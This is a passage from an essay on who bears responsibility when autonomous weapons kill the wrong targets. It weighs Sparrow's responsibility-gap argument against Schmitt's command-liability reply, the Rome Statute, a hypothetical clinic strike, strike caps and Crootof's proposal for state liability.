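All of these rules assume that people remain responsible. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon this would be false. He began from the view that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considered who that might be when a machine chooses the wrong target:

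1. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control what it will later choose.
2. The commander ordered the machine into battle but did not choose the target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame him for its choice.
3. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

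Sparrow concluded that nobody would be responsible and that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their officers don't fully control them, but who are too young to bear full responsibility.

The usual reply is that the commander who activates the weapon is responsible for what it does. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the laws of war, argued in 2013 that a person decides to deploy the weapon in a particular place and for a particular purpose, and that the law can judge that decision as it would judge an order to fire artillery. An officer who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians into a city has committed a crime, even if he chose none of the victims. Sparrow had expected this reply and accepted that armies could assign responsibility to the commander, but he thought it unfair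 to blame someone for an event he could not control.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his control if he knew or "should have known" about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, doesn't fit machines well because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one without intentions in the legal sense. Prosecutors would usually have to charge the commander with a crime of his own. Most war crimes in the statute require intent and knowledge, so the court would probably not convict a commander who was merely careless, though his own army could still punish him for neglecting his duty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

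A failure that nobody could have foreseen is the hardest case for both arguments. Suppose a drone that attacks radars has passed every test. A commander has good evidence of an enemy radar, limits the drone to 20 square kilometres and one hour, and checks the map for hospitals. But a clinic missing from every map has just switched on a new scanner. The scanner's signal reflects off a metal roof and happens to match the radar's, which no engineer had seen happen before. The drone hits the clinic and kills 12 people.

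The commander did not know that this would happen and had no reason to know. He is therefore not liable under the law's test, and the engineers would not be either. Schmitt's reply is right in that the commander can be made to report what he did and explain why, but it fails in that he doesn't deserve punishment. Sparrow was right that nobody is to blame for these deaths.

His conclusion that the weapon is wrong to use is much less convincing. An artillery shell with a hidden flaw can also fall on a clinic without anyone being at fault, and few people think this makes all artillery immoral. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that societies handle this problem with bridges and medicines by deciding how much risk is tolerable. A rare failure is then an accident unless the engineers fell short of that standard, in which case they are to blame. Sparrow could answer that the shell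 malfunctioned, while his imagined machine would choose its target for reasons of its own. But no present weapon seems to have reasons of its own, and the drone that hit the clinic was following a rule people had given it.

The law's test gives a different result the second time. Once the army knows that the drone can mistake a scanner for a radar, a commander who sends the same uncorrected drone near a clinic should have known what might happen. The test gives this result only if the army has told him about the problem. The Patriot had misidentified friendly aircraft in many exercises before the Tornado crew died, so the organisation had reason to know even if the crew at the launcher did not. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the school and the officers who approved the target used different databases. When an army scatters its knowledge like this, each person can truthfully say he did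 not know. This gap in responsibility is probably more common than the one Sparrow described, and it does not require an autonomous weapon.

A commander can also foresee that a weapon may fail without knowing how it will fail. Every officer knows that complex software contains faults nobody has found. If the commander with 40 drones sets no limits and a strange fault makes them attack 40 civilian vehicles, he could not have predicted that fault, but he could have predicted that any fault would repeat until the drones ran out. A cap of five attacks would have prevented 35 of the 40 attacks. It would be fair to hold him responsible for those 35, or to blame the superiors who gave him a weapon without a cap. No court has settled whether such general knowledge is enough for guilt. Written limits would make this question easier to answer, because investigators could check whether he had obeyed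 them instead of reconstructing what he understood about the software.

Human mistakes often go unpunished too. After the 2015 strike on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the American military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because investigators found that the crew had not meant to hit a medical facility. The military punished nobody for the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. People who object that machines would leave deaths without a culprit should therefore compare machines with existing armies, where this already happens.

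Crootof, the law professor who compared Minab with those strikes, proposed a way round the problem in 2016, arguing that a state should have to pay for serious harm that its autonomous weapons cause in violation of the laws of war, even if no individual acted with criminal intent. Victims would not have to prove what a commander knew. The state would also have a financial reason to limit its weapons, since 40 wrong attacks would cost more than five. However, it would have to accept a court's authority over its wars, which powerful states rarely do. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, but only in 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot the plane down, and without admitting legal liability.
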